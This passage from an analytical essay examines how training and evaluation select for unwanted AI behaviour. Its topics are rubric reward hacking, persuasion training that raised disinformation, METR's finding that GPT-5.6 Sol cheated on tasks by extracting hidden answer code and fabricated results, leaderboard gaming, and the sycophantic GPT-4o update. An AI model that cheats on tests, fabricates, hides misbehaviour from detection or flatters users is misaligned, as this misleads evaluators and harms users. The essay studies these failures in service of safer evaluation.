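where σ is the spread of true reward among answers, *K* is the permitted KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons. The fraction *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* is larger than the logarithm, further selection by the same data has nothing more to offer and may do harm. If every answer is relevant (*p* = 1), increasing the data from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 38 per cent. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this kind accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance.

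*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends much more on how accurately the reward model scores the best answers than on its average accuracy. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which selecting by a score that correlated at 0.94 with value still produced bad winners from large groups.

### Training by checklist

Researchers have since begun to train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. A medical rubric might give points for mentioning a drug's side effects and for telling the patient when to see a doctor. A rubric seems harder to satisfy with a bad answer than a single overall score, but several studies from 2026 found that rubric scores could still fail to match the quality of the answers.

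*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while items that penalise errors or other undesirable content carried 8.6 per cent. After training, answers satisfied 42.5 per cent of the heavily weighted reward items, up from 27.6 per cent, and 49.6 per cent of the penalty items, down slightly from 51.6 per cent.

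The way a rubric combines its points can also give a worse answer the higher score. Suppose a patient describes the symptoms of a heart attack, and the rubric gives three points for advising an ambulance and one point each for five lesser items, such as a friendly tone. An answer that has all five lesser items but doesn't advise an ambulance scores 5, while an answer that only advises an ambulance in a friendly tone scores 4.

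*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that models trained on such weighted sums learned to make up for a missing critical item with easy ones. Their answers covered more of the rubric but were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by separate criteria from physicians. Grouping the rubric's criteria into dimensions that must all be satisfied, so that a friendly tone can't make up for failing to mention an ambulance, made the answers more appropriate without reducing coverage. In medicine and dialogue, changing only how the points were combined was enough to change the result, but in science the wording of the criteria also mattered.

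A weak judge can also reward worse answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with a cheap AI judge and had three stronger models check its answers. The training reward rose while the stronger judges' scores fell. The cheap judge sometimes gave a high score for information that was absent from the answer. On questions outside the training domain, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had described. It proposes scoring each answer on a random selection of the criteria.

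Most of this evidence relies on better AI judges to show what worse ones missed, so it may not reveal faults that all the judges share. The physicians' criteria are a useful exception, although an AI judge applied them.

Reinforcement learning may also make models more likely to exploit loopholes in their tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. The survey calls this result suggestive because it comes from one test of one model family.

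### Competing for a simulated audience

Companies may want models that win customers rather than ones that score well on a checklist. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how pursuing that goal would affect the models' honesty. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages at a time and said which they preferred.

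El and Zou then trained the models using two methods. In the simpler one, the models trained only on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, and GPT-4o afterwards checked the messages for misrepresentation and other harms. The table gives the results for text feedback.

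| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
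| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled. In one post, a model trained with text feedback raised the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from "at least 78" to 80. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell by more than a quarter, even though the posts became more popular. In sales, Llama made about three more misleading pitches in every thousand.

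The paper's summary makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent. The summary's election figures come from two different models.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose again by 18 per cent and populist language in elections by 19 per cent. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. Some of the harms therefore depended on who the audience was.

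It is also unclear whether the audience rewarded deception itself. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail missing from the product description. Shoppers may like concrete details whether or not they are true. In Sober's terms, this would be selection for detail and selection of falsehood, because the model had few true details to offer. To find out, researchers would have to show the audience pairs of messages that differ only in whether a detail is true.

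Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly the advantage it had with the simulated shoppers. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over to humans, but the harm might not survive in a real market, where a customer who receives the wrong case can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications, but a reader who believes a false death toll may never learn that it was wrong, and so would have no reason to penalise it.

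### Test scores and cheating

After training, test scores help developers, customers and investors compare models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculates a widely cited score for software tasks called the *time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

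METR (2026) could not get a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
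|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can measure. The rule for scoring cheating still matters when ranking models. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success would multiply Sol's score by more than 20.

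In an invented example, model A honestly solves 50 out of 100 tasks, while model B honestly solves 45 and cheats on 20 others that it could not have solved. Choosing by a score that counts the cheated tasks as solved would favour model B, by 65 to 50.

1. If testers count cheating as success, B wins by 65 to 50.
2. If they count it as failure and catch every case, A wins by 50 to 45.
3. If they catch fewer than 15 of the 20 cases, B wins again, because the cases they miss count as successes.

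If detected cheating only forfeits credit, B loses nothing by cheating on tasks it would have failed anyway, even when detection is perfect. Such a rule therefore doesn't select against this kind of cheating, but one that subtracted points would. If two models cheat equally often, either rule favours the one whose cheating is harder to detect.

METR similarly worries that if later models misbehave much less than Sol, they may have learned to avoid detection rather than improved. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train on the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

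The cheating did not prevent OpenAI from launching Sol. R&D World quotes OpenAI's own report on the model, which acknowledges cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". None of this shows that OpenAI chose Sol because it cheated, and METR notes that cheating rates also depend on how testers word their instructions.

### The best of 27 variants

A developer can also improve a score by entering many models and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena, a ranking website that began in 2023, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and asks which they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests and found that a few companies could test variants in private and withhold the scores they did not like. Meta tested as many as 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

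Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and luck in the voting gives their measured scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring one will score about 20 points above its true level, while a rival of the same quality that enters once will on average score at its true level. The difference comes entirely from chance, as with drift, but readers of the ranking will take it for quality. If some variants really are better, picking the highest score also selects for some real quality, but the published score is still too high on average.

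Private testing also gives companies more questions and votes from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models that anyone can download together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

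The researchers interpret this as fitting models to the Arena rather than making them better in general. The experiment clearly shows the fitting, but visitors' questions presumably resemble what many people want from a chatbot, so some of the improvement could be useful elsewhere. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the rankings and had complained that the site showed its model too rarely. They disclose this. Their main proposal, to publish every score and allow no withdrawals, would also apply to Cohere.

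The Arena also did not guarantee that the public could use the version it ranked, so a company could attract customers with the score of one variant and supply them with a different variant.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version got through training and testing.

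OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back a model that users liked, and it released the update.

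By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first, shorter account, says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A person may approve of each flattering answer and still be worse off after weeks of them.

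OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block future releases even when test results look good. This changes the selection criterion, like Muir's switch from selecting single hens to selecting whole cages.

The episode is unusually good evidence because OpenAI reports both what it selected and why it regretted the result. But it published no figures from the A/B test, and it says only that the thumbs ratings probably contributed to the flattery. We can't tell whether the flattery would have occurred without them.

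### Advice that people like and its effect on them

The GPT-4o episode does not show whether flattery harms users or only annoys them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied its effects on people who had quarrelled with someone. They began by testing 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but the models told them they were not at fault in an average of 51 per cent of cases.

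The Decoder gives the example of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top answer on Reddit said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants read a person's account of a quarrel in which most people had judged the writer wrong, followed by either a flattering or a more critical AI answer. They rated the case from the writer's point of view. In the other, participants spent eight rounds discussing a past conflict of their own with a flattering or a non-flattering AI.

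| Effect of flattery, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People nevertheless rated the flattering answers about 9 per cent higher for quality in both experiments. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that even one conversation can have these effects.

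The researchers assigned people to the two kinds of AI at random, so the flattery caused the difference. It is easier to tell whether the flattery made people's judgement worse in the imagined quarrels, because those had an independent verdict. Nobody knows who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may not have been at fault. The study also measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

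If users return to the models they rate highly, their choices will favour flattery. Suppose that a flattering model keeps 90 per cent of its users each month and a candid one keeps 88 per cent. If both start with the same number of users and gain no new ones, the flattering model will have about 70 per cent more after two years. The experiments do not show that this happens. People said they were willing to return, but the researchers did not check whether they did, or whether they grew tired of the praise. The other people in the quarrels, who received fewer apologies, had no say in which model did better.

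### When the criterion works and when people overrule it

In the reward experiments, selection made answers better before it made them worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern more generally, with high scores accompanying real quality early in training. A developer who stops in time, collects fresh judgements or combines the criteria more sensibly can keep much of the gain. For example, the rubric that did not let easy items replace critical ones improved the medical answers without reducing their coverage.

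Models also start from human writing, which contains a good deal of ordinary decency. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values from this writing and, unlike animals, have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. This plausibly explains where helpful behaviour comes from, but he offers no measurements. A model can also learn to flatter or cheat without such a drive.

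AI companies sometimes reject models that would sell. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on their election task, OpenAI's system blocked the job because it concerned elections. They found no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is stronger evidence that companies do this, because people were already using the update and the test users had liked it.

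A developer could also reject a capable model before releasing it, for instance because it took unauthorized actions in tests. Rejecting it would be domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

OpenAI reportedly still plans to build later models on the base model. A base model is the result of the first and longest stage of training, before the developer shapes how it behaves with users. A new version could avoid the fault if it came from the later training. If the fault came from the base model, the developer would have to train it away and test whether that had worked.

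Repeated testing can also let a faulty version through by chance. Suppose that every new version still has the fault, and that the test misses it one time in ten. If the developer makes ten versions and the errors are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The developer would then release a version that passed by luck, much like a company that publishes the best of its 27 scores. Requiring each version also to pass a second, independent test with the same miss rate would reduce the chance to about 10 per cent.
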